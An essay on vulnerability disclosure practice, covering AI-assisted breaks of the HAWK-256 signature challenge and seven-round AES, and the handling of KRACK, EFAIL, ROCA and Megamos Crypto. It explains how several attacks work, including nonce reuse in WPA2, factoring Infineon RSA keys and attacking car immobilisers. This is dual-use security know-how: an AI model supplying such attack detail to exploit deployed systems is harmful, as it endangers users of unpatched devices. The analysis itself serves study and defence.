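HAWK-256 is a challenge instance, published for people to attack. *HAWK*, the scheme's specification (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), describes it as too weak to submit to NIST but a good target, because breaking it would take real effort and teach the designers something. Challenge instances like this let an attacker prove a result by producing a key, without harming anyone.

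Straznickas and Weis recovered the secret keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, and every attempt succeeded. Their released program should take about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to The Hacker News. It ends by signing a message with the recovered key and checking the signature with the designers' own software. Anyone can test the attack on a newly generated key. The program accepts only HAWK-256 keys, though the published method covers all HAWK key sizes.

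A solved challenge proves less about the full-size scheme than about the challenge itself. Estimates of the computation needed to attack HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 still rest on a mathematical proof and a model of what computers can do. The gap between challenge and full-size scheme can be even wider, as with McEliece, an encryption scheme that relies on error-correcting codes. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reports solving a McEliece challenge called TII-252 in six minutes on a laptop, with an attack that came out of AI experiments. The recovered key is easy to check, but the attack works only for particular parameters, and Saarinen does not present it as evidence against the version of McEliece that is now an international standard.

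### What the weeks of notice bought

Anthropic told the designers about the attack some time in June, four to eight weeks before publication. It also sent advance copies to US government and industry partners. On 28 July it published the paper and the code and announced the attack on NIST's mailing list. The cryptographer Daniel Apon replied within hours that the result had been independently verified, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). The designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

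The team withdrew HAWK so quickly because it had already checked the result. Early notice also improved the paper. Straznickas and Weis thank the team for reviewing the work, and especially for help in crediting earlier researchers, which they say is harder when an AI has assembled the argument. That help mattered because the designers already knew most of the ingredients and had developed some of them. Telling the team first was also courteous, since it had spent years on HAWK and could now announce its decision with reasons instead of improvising a defence in public. Anthropic's researchers were also outsiders with a machine-found result, and if it had been wrong, an announcement from a large company could have damaged a sound scheme.

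The first argument for posting the attack openly is that keeping it private protected no users. NIST had asked the public to keep attacking the candidates, and Liu (2025) repeated the request on its mailing list in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. Several people were doing so while the attack was private. On 25 June Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*, posted a different attack, which they believed would run in polynomial time if four unproven assumptions held. Saarinen spent two days and perhaps a few hundred prompts implementing this attack with AI help. One of its central steps succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at a toy size of 8 and in none of 51 trials at size 16, while HAWK-512 has size 512. By 30 June Nelson and colleagues had accepted that one assumption failed. In their note they thank the HAWK team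 for its responses, so the designers may have been discussing this attack while keeping a better one private.

Open posting had exposed the error within five days, so Anthropic's result could have been checked that way instead of through a private review. Still, the waste was probably modest. Saarinen might have tested the rival attack anyway, because a polynomial-time break would have been far worse for HAWK than Anthropic's.

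Other researchers lost priority. Hengyi Luo had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with little human guidance, to produce an attack described in a draft dated 17 July. Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026) submitted another, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*, to the Cryptology ePrint Archive on 30 July. Both attacks require searches in dimension 385 for HAWK-512, compared with 257 for Anthropic's. They took different routes to a weaker result and were still worth having, but the researchers might have chosen another problem had they known about Anthropic's attack. Cong Ling, a co-author of the June attack, told the mailing list that the team had been "outpaced by AI".

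Luo used another company's model to find a related weakness within weeks of Anthropic's private report. If HAWK had been in use, a long embargo would have been risky because the secret might not have lasted.

The notice to the designers seems to me only partly justified. They could run the attack in an afternoon, so a week or two would probably have been enough for most of the checking.

The advance copies to government and industry are harder to defend, because the recipients had nothing to repair. They make more sense as practice for handling a worse discovery. Anthropic says it consulted both groups before publishing, so part of the delay may have had little to do with HAWK.

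### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic published a second result the same day, an attack on a version of AES-128 that scrambles each block of data in seven rounds instead of the full ten. Cryptographers study shortened ciphers to measure the full cipher's security margin.

In a meet-in-the-middle attack like this one, the attacker fills a large table with partial calculations, then works from the other end and looks for a match. The best earlier version, from 2013, had to try all 256 values of one unknown byte at one stage. Mythos found a fingerprint of the data that stays the same whichever value is correct, so one lookup replaces 256. Computing the fingerprint in the obvious way would take more time than it saves, so Mythos also found several shortcuts that make it much faster to compute. The running time falls from 2^99 to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4, which is 200 to 800 times faster.

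The attacker must still persuade someone to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under one key. A variant that balances messages against computing time lowers the total from 2^99 to 2^96.3, a factor of about six and a half. This is a respectable step in a long line of research, but it matters much less than the HAWK attack, which removed a serious contender for a standard.

AES protects a large share of the world's data, but Anthropic could publish this attack as if AES were only a candidate because nobody uses the seven-round version. There was no one to warn and nothing to patch. This argument depends on how far the shortened cipher is from the real one. Researchers attack seven rounds partly to learn techniques that might work on more, and an attack on nine rounds that looked easy to extend would be a strong hint about how to attack a system in use. This attack falls three rounds short of the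 full ten, and the best known attack on all ten is only about four times faster than trying every key.

Checking the AES result was much harder than checking HAWK. Nobody can run 2^89 operations, so the attack can't be checked by recovering a key. Anthropic's code recovers a full key only from a small imitation of AES with a 24-bit key. For the real seven-round cipher, it measures separate parts of the attack and projects the total. The model took about a week to find and refine the method, which cost roughly $100,000. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it, and the team spent several hundred hours learning enough cryptography to check the claim and write the paper.

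If models keep producing results at this rate, checking will take most of the effort. On the mailing list, Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a reduced target, and Apon called for a common standard for judging such claims. Both would help, but a proof checker only confirms that a theorem follows from its assumptions, and an expert still has to decide whether the theorem describes the real cipher. AI can also speed up checking, as Saarinen's two days on the June attack showed.

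Anthropic ended its announcement with the harder question of how researchers should react if a model finds an attack that immediately affects systems in use. It thought that academia, government and industry would all have to help answer it. The handling of HAWK is a poor guide, because ten named designers could test the attack on a practice key and retire the scheme with one message. Nobody could retire AES overnight, an advance copy of an attack on it would be dangerous in itself, and a second model might find the same flaw long before the world had moved to another cipher. Before the end of the year, Anthropic and OpenAI had both withheld findings.

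## KRACK, a flaw in Wi-Fi encryption reported to many vendors

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef, a researcher at the Belgian university KU Leuven, found a flaw in WPA2, the protocol that encrypts most Wi-Fi connections. Unlike HAWK, which had ten designers and no known users, WPA2 ran on almost every phone, laptop and router. Vanhoef called the attack KRACK, short for key reinstallation attack. Because the flaw was in the Wi-Fi standard, even products that followed the standard correctly were vulnerable, and dozens of companies had to write a fix. Vanhoef told them privately and published on 16 October 2017, about three months after his first reports.

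### How a repeated message exposes traffic

A device joining a protected network exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router. Both sides already share a secret, such as one based on the Wi-Fi password. In message 1 the access point sends a random number, and in message 2 the device replies with its own. Each side combines the shared secret with both numbers to get a new session key. Message 3 prompts the device to install this key, meaning start encrypting with it, and the device acknowledges message 3 with message 4.

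The device numbers its packets. It mixes the session key K with the packet number n to produce a stream of random-looking bits, S(K, n), and combines this with the plaintext p to get the ciphertext:

c = p ⊕ S(K, n)

Installing the key sets the packet counter to zero. This is safe if the device installs each key only once, because then no counter value repeats under the same key.

But radio messages get lost. If message 4 doesn't arrive, the access point sends message 3 again, and the device installs the same key a second time and resets its counter. An attacker can make this happen. They set up a copy of the access point on another radio channel, lure the device to it, and pass messages between the two sides without being able to read them. When message 4 comes, they block it. The access point repeats message 3, and the device starts reusing packet numbers. Two packets with the same number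 then satisfy

c ⊕ c′ = p ⊕ p′

so an attacker who knows one plaintext can compute the other. In the version that Vanhoef (2018), in *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse*, presents, the known plaintext is message 4 itself, which the device sends first in the clear and then encrypted.

The attack does not reveal the Wi-Fi password or the session key, and the attacker has to be within radio range. Edge noted in *KRACK, ROCA, and device insecurity* (2017) that KRACK was less dangerous than it first appeared because web traffic usually has a second layer of encryption, HTTPS. The problem was worse on Android 6.0 and later, where the Wi-Fi software erased the key from memory after installing it. A repeated message 3 then made the software install an all-zero key, which let anyone decrypt the traffic. About half of all Android devices had this flaw.

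WPA2 had survived 14 years of scrutiny. Researchers had proved that the handshake kept the key secret and, separately, that the encryption was secure, but Vanhoef points out that nobody had proved the two were secure together.

Vendors could fix the flaw with a simple change that made a device refuse to install a key it was already using. Patched devices still worked with unpatched ones, so each vendor could update its own products without waiting for the others. That is unusual for a flaw in a protocol's rules, and it made a deadline of a few months realistic.

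### Ninety-four days for some, none for others

Vanhoef submitted his paper to a conference on 19 May, so its reviewers could have known about the flaw eight weeks before any vendor did. Around 14 July he wrote to the makers of the products he had tested. Their replies convinced him that the flaw was in the standard itself, and he asked the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which had also handled the SSH report in 2008, to contact the other vendors. The later dates in this table come from CERT/CC's *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated* (2017).

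| Who | Told | Days before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of products Vanhoef had tested | about 14 July | 94 |
| OpenBSD | 15 July | 93 |
| Most vendors CERT/CC contacted, such as D-Link and Netgear | 28 August | 49 |
| Broadcom and Cypress, which make Wi-Fi chips | 30 August | 47 |
| Espressif, another chip maker | 22 September | 24 |
| MikroTik, a router maker | 28 September | 18 |
| LANCOM, a router maker | 16 October | 0 |

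CERT/CC recorded only its own notices, so some of these companies may have heard earlier from Vanhoef or a supplier. Most had slightly more than the 45 days that CERT/CC normally allows before publishing. More than 30 affected vendors have no notice date, and LANCOM said it learned of the flaw on the day of publication.

The vendors with the most notice did not always finish first. MikroTik released its fix the week before publication, and LANCOM promised patches within four days of hearing about the flaw. D-Link had 49 days' notice but was still waiting for its chip suppliers' firmware on 19 October. A longer embargo might have helped D-Link, but telling the chip makers first would probably have been more useful.

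A similar delay affected projects that reuse other people's software. The FreeBSD project, which makes a free operating system, learned of the flaw on 28 August. The makers of pfSense, a firewall based on FreeBSD, could not start on their own fix until FreeBSD released its corrections on 17 October, a day after the attack became public.

The embargo protected Microsoft customers who had automatic updates, because the company released its fix on 10 October, before the details came out. On publication day, Vanhoef withheld his program for exploiting the Android flaw so that people would have time to update. The embargo only delayed the danger for devices that would never get an update.

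### OpenBSD's early fix

OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, released its fix on 30 August, 47 days before publication. Vanhoef had told the project about the flaw on 15 July and suggested a patch. At that point he planned to publish around the end of August. Theo de Raadt, OpenBSD's leader, objected that holding back a finished patch for a month discourages open-source developers. As a compromise, Vanhoef let the project release its fix without explaining what it was for. Edge quotes Vanhoef as later saying that "in hindsight this was a bad decision", because others might find the flaw by reading the patch. Vanhoef said that OpenBSD would in future hear about flaws closer to the end of an embargo.

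*Embargoes handling*, on isopenbsdsecu.re, reproduces a statement in which the OpenBSD developer Stefan Sperling gives the project's side. OpenBSD had agreed to wait six weeks but complained that this was too long. The developers had already started preparing the release when CERT/CC's involvement pushed publication back to October. They kept to the original date, and Sperling says Vanhoef agreed to that too. They worried that others who knew of the flaw might use it against OpenBSD's users: "we have no idea who the other insiders are."

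Both sides say that Vanhoef gave permission, so OpenBSD did not break its word. They disagree about whether he was doing the project a favour or keeping to the original deal. The dates support OpenBSD's account. On the day KRACK became public, Fichtner (2017), in *OpenBSD Repremianded for Patching Krack Attacks Vunerability*, pointed out that 30 August matched Vanhoef's first proposal, the end of August.

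Sperling's worry about insiders was also reasonable. CERT/CC says it may share unpublished flaws with outside experts, its own sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure, as well as vendors. But most vendors had heard from CERT/CC only two days before OpenBSD's release, so keeping to the old date protected OpenBSD's users at some risk to other vendors' users.

### What the patch gave away

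OpenBSD's one-sentence public description of the fix named the flaw almost exactly: "State transition errors could cause reinstallation of old WPA keys." The code in OpenBSD (2017) revealed more. When message 1 arrives, the patched system records that it expects a new key. When message 3 arrives, it installs the key only if that record exists, then deletes the record. A second message 3 therefore only prints a warning about an unexpected key update.

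Anyone comparing the old and new code could see that the old code installed the key again when message 3 was repeated. They still had to realise that this reset the packet counter, which was visible in the old code, and that reusing the counter exposes traffic, which cryptographers already knew. Vanhoef had found the flaw in much the same way, by noticing the function that installs keys while reading OpenBSD's code and wondering what would happen if the system called it twice.

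Nobody has reported finding KRACK through the patch, but the security developer Brad Spengler recognised a different flaw, Stack Clash, that way in the same year. Stack Clash was a weakness in how several operating systems separated two areas of a program's memory. OpenBSD published a related change on 18 May 2017, a month before the embargo ended. Spengler, who was outside the embargo, wrote on a mailing list archived by Openwall (2017) that this change, combined with hints on the list about a problem shared by several systems, was enough to identify the flaw. Spengler had the advantage of having discussed the same weakness publicly in 2010. But a skilled attacker might have similar knowledge, and language models now make it much easier to work back from a patch to a flaw, as Silvanovich warned.

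A silent patch therefore protects the users who install it but gives a clue to anyone who wants to attack the rest. The exposure may last only a few days when there is one vendor with automatic updates, but with KRACK it could have lasted nearly seven weeks for users of every other system.

### EFAIL, out a day early

In May 2018 another embargo broke just before it was due to end. A team that included Sebastian Schinzel had found EFAIL, a set of attacks on email encrypted with OpenPGP or S/MIME, the two main standards. An attacker who can alter an encrypted message can make the recipient's mail program send the attacker the decrypted text, as Schneier on Security's *What "Efail" Tells Us About Email Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* explains.

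S/MIME commonly used CBC, the same chained mode as SSH. In CBC, flipping a bit in one ciphertext block flips the matching bit in the next plaintext block. An attacker who knows a little of the plaintext can use this to insert a web image whose address contains the rest of the message. When the mail program tries to load the image, it sends that text to the attacker's server.

The researchers sent a confidential report to the developers of GnuPG, the best-known OpenPGP software, on 24 November 2017, according to Koch (2018), in *Efail or OpenPGP is safer than S/MIME*. Werner Koch, GnuPG's main author, replied within hours. He thought GnuPG was not at fault, because it printed an error when a message lacked its usual protection against tampering. *A unified timeline* quotes him as saying that Enigmail, an encryption add-on for the Thunderbird mail program, was "doing something wrong" if it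 ignored that error. The researchers asked Koch for a phone call, but he never replied. Enigmail said in early December that it would release fixes in about a week.

The team planned to publish on 15 May 2018. A day earlier, one of the researchers tweeted about the flaws, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, posted a warning without technical details, according to TechTarget's *Efail disclosure troubles highlight branded vulnerability issues*. According to Rants of a deranged squirrel's *Efail* (2018), EFF urged people to turn off or remove, without delay, any software that decrypted their PGP messages for them. The warning was meant to give users a day to protect themselves before the details came out.

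They got about two hours before Koch posted an explanation of the flaw, according to Gizmodo's *New PGP Encryption Exploits Are Being Discovered Almost Every Other Day*. Thunderbird was still testing a fix for the last known attack and expected to release it that week (Tech Monitor).

In a statement published by Proton, the developers of Enigmail, Mailvelope and Proton Mail and the inventor of PGP called the claims about PGP "highly misleading and potentially dangerous". They said the flaws were in certain mail programs and OpenPGP itself was sound. Matthew Green defended the researchers in Cryptography Engineering's *Was the Efail disclosure horribly screwed up?*. He found most of the reasons for the backlash hard to defend and noted that S/MIME programs had fared very badly. Schinzel later said he would probably not issue an advance warning again, because it hadn't worked and people had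 misunderstood its purpose (University of Fribourg).

EFF had some reason to warn people early, because the attack was easy to copy, some fixes weren't ready, and users could protect themselves by turning off a feature. But without the details, users couldn't tell whether their mail program was vulnerable, so the advice also reached people who didn't need to change anything. Publishing a list of vulnerable programs with the warning would have avoided that problem.

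The warning also made the secret much harder to keep. It named the affected technology and the remedy, and it set off a public argument in which Koch wanted to defend his software. Something similar had happened to Dan Kaminsky, who announced a serious flaw in the internet's address system a month before explaining it. In *regarding embargoes*, a 2016 post on the blog flak, the OpenBSD developer Ted Unangst recalls that other people worked out the flaw and it leaked early.

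### Why large embargoes leak, and what a researcher can do

The risk of a leak grows quickly with the number of parties told about an attack, even if each is unlikely to leak it. Any of them could do so through carelessness, disagreement or malice. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 1% chance of leaking the attack, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak would be about 10% with the 11 vendors who heard about the SSH flaw, and about 40% with 50, roughly the number CERT/CC told about KRACK.

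People fairly often break embargoes by honest mistake. Unangst's post describes a time he did so with LibreSSL, OpenBSD's version of a widely used encryption library. He and his colleagues saw that fixes for some of the secret flaws had become public, assumed that the whole embargo was over, and released their own patches, but the more serious flaws were still secret. Unangst found it hard to keep track of what outsiders didn't know when he knew everything.

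Parties also differ in how much they gain from secrecy. A company that is still writing a fix needs the flaw to stay secret. A developer with a finished patch, such as OpenBSD, leaves users exposed by waiting to release it. Someone who thinks the flaw belongs to another project, as Koch did, has little to gain from staying quiet.

Punishing that project for releasing early by leaving it out of the next advance notice mostly hurts its users, who then have to wait for a patch after everyone else has one. Leaving parties out can also favour large companies over small ones, since a big customer base is a good argument for early access.

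A researcher can reduce these risks by telling people in stages. Chip makers and developers of widely copied software should hear first, because others depend on their fixes. Vendors who can release an update quickly can hear much later. If the risk of a leak depends on how many parties know and for how long, staging also makes a leak less likely. Telling ten key suppliers 45 days earlier adds a combined 450 days of risk, but cutting the notice for 40 other vendors from 49 days to 14 removes 1,400.

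Vanhoef recommends part of this approach. He advises developing and testing open-source patches in private, then sharing them over private mailing lists a week before publication. He also recommends setting a clear deadline. With KRACK, he had promised OpenBSD a date before he knew how many products were vulnerable, and extending it later caused much of the quarrel. It would have been better to ask a few trusted vendors how widespread the flaw was before promising anyone a date.

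Some of the work could be done only after publication. An outsider, John Van Boxtel, found that a newer version of the Linux Wi-Fi software could also install the all-zero key. In their 2018 paper *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed the standard's official countermeasure and found mistakes in some vendors' patches.

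## ROCA and Megamos Crypto, flaws in chips already sold

In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic found a flaw that was much harder to repair than KRACK, which vendors could fix with a small software change. Chips from the German company Infineon had been generating weak secret keys for identity cards, passports, laptops and login tokens, and no update could strengthen a key already in use. In 2012 researchers in the Netherlands had broken Megamos Crypto, a chip in the keys of millions of cars, partly because its cipher was badly designed. Both teams had to decide how long to keep quiet about flaws that the maker could not simply patch.

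### How Infineon's chips chose their primes

ROCA, the Infineon flaw, affected RSA, a widely used method for signing and encrypting. An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes p and q. Anyone who can compute p and q from N can sign as the key's owner and read messages encrypted to that key.

Software normally finds a large prime by picking random numbers and testing each one, which is slow on a smartcard. Infineon's library took a shortcut, probably to save time, according to Nemec, Sys and colleagues, in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*. It built every prime in the form

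p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

Here M is the product of at least the first few dozen primes (2 × 3 × 5 × 7 and so on), k and a are random, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M. No number of this form is divisible by any of these small primes, so the chip wastes less time on candidates that aren't prime. But M is nearly as long as p, which leaves little room for randomness. In a 512-bit key, k and a together supply only 99 bits of randomness for each 256-bit prime.

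The shortcut also left a mark on the public key. Both primes leave a remainder that is a power of 65537, so their product N does too. A toy version with M = 11 × 37 = 407 shows the effect. Dividing 65537 by either 11 or 37 leaves 10. The powers of 10 leave only 1 or 10 when divided by 11, and only 1, 10 or 26 when divided by 37. Take the primes p = 1231 and q = 1321, which both fit the pattern:

| Number | Remainder after dividing by 11 | Remainder after dividing by 37 |
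|---|---|---|
| p = 1231 | 10 | 10 |
| q = 1321 | 1 | 26 |
| N = 1,626,151 | 10 | 1 |

Someone who sees only N can check whether both of its remainders are on the short lists. An ordinary RSA key could leave any of ten remainders when divided by 11 and any of 36 when divided by 37, so about one in 60 passes both checks by chance. When the product also includes 97 and 331, about one ordinary key in 1.9 million passes. The full test takes microseconds, and Nemec and colleagues recorded no errors on three million Infineon keys and a million others.

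Infineon's shortcut was close to a sound method. Bernstein and Lange (2017), in *Reconstructing ROCA*, point to a generator published in 2006 that starts from a random number and repeatedly multiplies it by a fixed one, which can reach every allowed remainder. Infineon used only the powers of the fixed number, which reach very few.

Outside cryptographers might have noticed this quickly, but Infineon apparently never published the method for review. Germany's information security office had certified it, and Infineon said the process had revealed no mathematical weakness. Nemec and colleagues could not see the library's code, so they worked out the pattern by studying the keys it produced. They complain that certifiers award extra points for keeping a design secret, which discourages the kind of review that NIST's candidates get.

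### The cost of factoring a key

The mark also makes N easier to factor. In the toy example, an attacker who guesses that p leaves remainder 10 after division by 407 only has to try 10, 417, 824 and 1231, and the fourth divides N. Real primes have far too many possible values of k to try in turn, but an algorithm by Don Coppersmith can calculate k directly if the attacker knows the remainder of p after division by a number with at least about a quarter as many bits as N.

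For a 2048-bit key, the attacker therefore needs a divisor of about 512 bits, and M has 971 bits. Finding the remainder for the whole of M would take up to 2^255 guesses. Nemec and colleagues dropped some of the small primes from M, leaving a divisor of 553 bits. The powers of 65537 repeat much sooner with this smaller divisor, as the toy example has six possible remainders for 407 but only two for 11, and this cut the number of guesses to 2^34. Each guess takes longer as the divisor approaches the 512-bit limit, so they searched for the divisor that would minimize the total time at each key length.

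The times below are worst cases for one processor core. The average time is half as long, and an attacker can divide the work among any number of machines.

| Key length | Guesses using all of M | Guesses after the reduction | Worst-case time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 2^61 | 2^19 | 1.9 hours |
| 1024 bits | 2^134 | 2^29 | 97 days |
| 2048 bits | 2^255 | 2^34 | 141 years |
| 3072 bits | 2^255 | 2^99 | 3 × 10^25 years |
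| 4096 bits | 2^434 | 2^55 | 1.3 billion years |

An attacker with 10,000 cores would need less than three days on average to break a 2048-bit key. The 4096-bit keys are weaker than the 3072-bit ones because the library used the same M for 3072-bit keys as for 2048-bit keys, so the attacker could drop fewer primes from M when attacking a 3072-bit key.

Nemec and colleagues factored randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. Factoring a random 2048-bit key would have taken too much computing time, so they generated 137,000 keys on an affected card and used their known primes to choose 24 to test. The figure of 141 years is an estimate, but it is based on the number of guesses and the time per guess, which are both easy to measure.

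### Eight months for Infineon, two for Estonia

The researchers found the flaw at the start of 2017, according to Enigma Bridge, a company where two of them also worked. They reported it to Infineon early that year. The public warning came about eight months later, on 16 October. It included a short technical summary and a tool for testing keys, but left out the method of factoring them. The full paper appeared on 30 October.

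Estonia had more to lose than most countries because its citizens use their identity cards to sign contracts, vote online and log in to nearly 5,000 services. Yet it learned of the flaw only on 30 August, from the researchers. The Estonian Information System Authority says in its 2018 review, *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability*, that both the vendors and the official international channels failed to warn it.

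The authority told the public six days later. *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) described the risk as theoretical and said that all the card's functions remained valid. Schneier on Security's *Security Flaw in Estonian National ID Card* (2017) reports that the authority also restricted access to its database of public keys. This made it harder to collect keys in bulk, but it also let attentive readers infer, almost six weeks before the agreed date, that the attack probably started from the public key.

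When the researchers' summary came out on 16 October, Estonia's police, who issue the cards, still saw no reason to suspend any, according to *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. They planned to begin updating cards in November. On 2 November, three days after the full paper appeared, the government announced it would block every affected card. The police suspended the certificates of 760,000 cards the next day, so owners had to update their cards before using them online again. Prime Minister Jüri Ratas explained that the flaw had attracted attention once people realised it affected cards and computers worldwide (Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017)).

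Estonia could repair its cards because they also supported elliptic-curve cryptography, which did not use Infineon's primes. Engineers wrote an update that switched each card to new elliptic-curve keys, and owners could install it at home with a card reader. By 8 December, about 330,000 of the roughly 800,000 affected cards had the update, according to *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017). Other countries revoked their certificates outright, but Estonia suspended its certificates, so people could keep their cards and renew them. Older signatures stayed valid because each had a time stamp proving it was made before the flaw was known (Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*).

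Estonia handled the repair better than the warnings. The *Estonian eID article* (2017) from EDRi, a digital rights group, lists a series of shifting statements. In late September, for example, the authority advised regular users to renew their cards but gave no such advice to other holders, whose cards were just as weak. Officials also reassured voters that breaking all 750,000 cards would be too expensive, at €80,000 each or €60 billion in total. But an attacker wouldn't need to break every card to swing an election, or more than one to impersonate a particular person. Bernstein and Lange thought the true cost was thousands of times lower. Ars Technica reported a smaller reduction, to perhaps $2,000 of electricity per card using graphics processors. Even at that price, breaking 10,000 cards would cost $20 million, which a hostile government could afford.

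The authority knows of no case in which anyone misused a card. EDRi replied that nobody can be certain. A signature made with a stolen key looks exactly like a real one, so abuse could easily have gone unnoticed.

Infineon got more than the six months that researchers usually allow for hardware. But it could fix only the chips it had not yet sold, and the people who had to replace the weak keys on Estonia's cards learned of the problem nearly seven months after Infineon did. If Estonia had been told in March, its update might have been ready before the October announcement. Telling governments early is risky, since Estonia went public within a week and other countries might have done the same. But a private warning to the few countries that relied most on the chips, with an agreed date for going public, would probably have been worth that risk.

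### A week to rebuild the attack

ROCA's discoverers published a tool for finding weak keys two weeks before their paper, hoping people would replace those keys before attackers learned how to exploit them. Bernstein and Lange decided to see how long the details of the attack would stay secret. Without working on it full time, they had the main ideas within a day and a working attack within a week, which was 5–25% faster than the one the discoverers had announced.

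They started with the source code of the testing tool, which listed the remainders that marked an Infineon key. For division by 37, they noticed that the listed remainders, 1, 10 and 26, are exactly those left by powers of 10. They guessed that the secret primes p and q followed the same rule as their product N. The paper's title, which had already been announced, contained the name Coppersmith and so pointed to a known family of algorithms for finding a prime factor when its remainder is known.

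The next day Bernstein and Lange wrote to the discoverers with a simpler guess, that the chip used powers of one fixed number for all the small primes together, and the discoverers confirmed it. To find the number, Bernstein and Lange downloaded a large collection of public keys for encrypted email and ran the published tests to pick out the Infineon ones. Dividing these by 2 × 11 × 37 × 97 × 331 left only six different remainders, all powers of 65537. They then wrote the attack, and the discoverers confirmed that it worked on real Infineon keys.

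Bernstein and Lange kept the details private until 5 November, after the paper was out. Until then they posted only hashes of their notes and emails, short digital fingerprints that did not reveal the contents but would let them prove later what they had known.

The discoverers did help, by confirming the pair's guess and pointing out that Infineon's primes fell in a narrower range than the pair had assumed. The narrower range made the second version faster. An attacker would not have had this help, but could have bought an Infineon card and checked any guess against keys made on it.

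Hiding the tool's code would not have protected the secret for much longer, because attackers can use any test that identifies weak keys for their owners. The discoverers also offered an online service that tested keys. An attacker could have used it to separate affected keys from ordinary ones, then looked for the pattern in the affected keys, as Bernstein and Lange did.

In August 2016 some of the same researchers had published a survey of RSA keys from many sources, which showed that Infineon's were visibly not random. The survey was public for months before anyone warned Infineon, and anyone with an affected card could have noticed the same thing. Bernstein and Lange's "best guess" is that serious attackers found the flaw years before 2017 and exploited it quietly, though they have no direct evidence.

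After the reconstruction, the security researcher Halvar Flake called embargoes "not great" and partial disclosure worse. Bernstein (2017) replied that Infineon was mainly at fault for selling an insecure product and then delaying public awareness for nine months. The October warning still helped people who replaced their keys at once, because attackers had to rebuild the attack first, but it gave them a lead of about one week instead of two. Estonia waited because the paper had not been published, and for perhaps ten days its cards were exposed to anyone who could rebuild the attack as quickly as Bernstein and Lange.

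### Megamos Crypto and its secret cipher

An immobiliser stops a car's engine from starting unless the right key is present. A chip in the key proves by radio that it knows a secret number also stored in the car. Thales, a French company, designed the Megamos Crypto cipher in the mid-1990s and licensed it to EM Microelectronic, a Swiss chip maker. EM sold the chips to Delphi, which built immobilisers for Volkswagen and other car makers.

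Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Barış Ege, then all at Radboud University in the Netherlands, began studying the chip because local police were seeing car thefts they couldn't explain. The cipher was a trade secret, so the three extracted it from Tango Programmer, a €1,000 product from a Bulgarian company that makes replacement car keys. In Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015), in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto*, they describe three attacks:

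| Weakness | What the attacker needs | Work | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cipher's internal state has 56 bits, though the secret key has 96 | Two recorded exchanges between car and key | About 2^49 encryptions and a 12-terabyte table | Redesign the cipher |
| Anyone can overwrite the secret on many chips, 16 bits at a time | Radio access to the key and the car | 30 minutes | Lock the chip's memory |
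| Some car makers set the first 32 bits of the secret to zero | Two recorded exchanges | A few minutes on a laptop, with a 1.5-terabyte table | Choose random secrets |

The overwriting attack is fast because the attacker searches only three 16-bit blocks of the 96-bit secret, each with 65,536 possible values, then calculates the rest. Verdult and colleagues used it to start the engines of several cars.

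Car makers could prevent the two attacks that need less computation by setting up new chips properly, and owners with a suitable radio device could lock the memory of their own car keys. Only replacing the cipher would stop the attack on the cipher itself. Verdult and colleagues wrote that a better chip would have cost at most a dollar more, and they were surprised that makers of $50,000 cars had not switched.

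### Volkswagen goes to court

The researchers told EM about the flaws in November 2012, nine months before they were due to present their paper at the USENIX Security conference in Washington. EM reacted slowly, according to Communications of the ACM (2013). Volkswagen learned of the paper only on 23 May 2013, less than three months before the conference. It asked the researchers to remove the cipher from the paper, and when they refused, it sued in the English High Court. On 25 June, Mr Justice Birss granted a temporary injunction barring them from publishing key sections of the paper, pending a full trial.

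English courts are supposed to be very reluctant to block publication before a trial unless the claimant will probably win. The judge thought that Volkswagen or Thales would probably prove a breach of confidence, because of how the researchers had obtained the cipher. Both sides accepted, for the purposes of the hearing, that people may take apart a product they have bought to learn its secrets. But the origins of Tango Programmer were "murky", according to motorlaw's *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), and the researchers had made little effort to find out whether its makers had got the cipher legitimately.

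The judge then weighed academic freedom against "another high value, the security of millions of Volkswagen cars", and feared that publication would lead to more thefts. The order allowed the researchers to publish the rest of the paper, so they could still show their colleagues that they had found a weakness.

The researchers argued that they had followed the usual practice of responsible disclosure. The judge accepted that they were not to blame for Volkswagen hearing so late, but he thought a responsible person would have recognised the company's interest in protecting its cars and agreed to wait. He held that going ahead anyway was inconsistent with responsible disclosure, and that the researchers' "mantra" was a way to justify what they had already decided to do.

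Robert Carolina, a lawyer, and Kenneth Paterson, one of the cryptographers behind the 2009 attack on SSH, criticised this part of the judgment in a commentary that barnoldlaw (2013) quotes. They argued that the judge had defined responsible disclosure as telling the manufacturer in advance, and had missed the fixed publication date that gives companies a reason to hurry. They also said that nine months' notice was longer than the usual six for hardware, and that the injunction could not keep the cipher from a determined thief, because the court had heard that a laboratory could extract it from the chip for about €50,000.

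Carolina and Paterson are right about the custom, but the judge had a reasonable concern. If a flaw is permanent, the maker can't repair existing cars however long publication is delayed, so the date only affects when more thieves learn how to steal them. Some of the affected cars would be scrapped during a longer delay, though two years is short compared with the life of a car. The delay also kept useful advice from owners, because Verdult and colleagues withdrew the whole paper, including the instructions for locking a key's memory. At the conference they could present only the background to their work.

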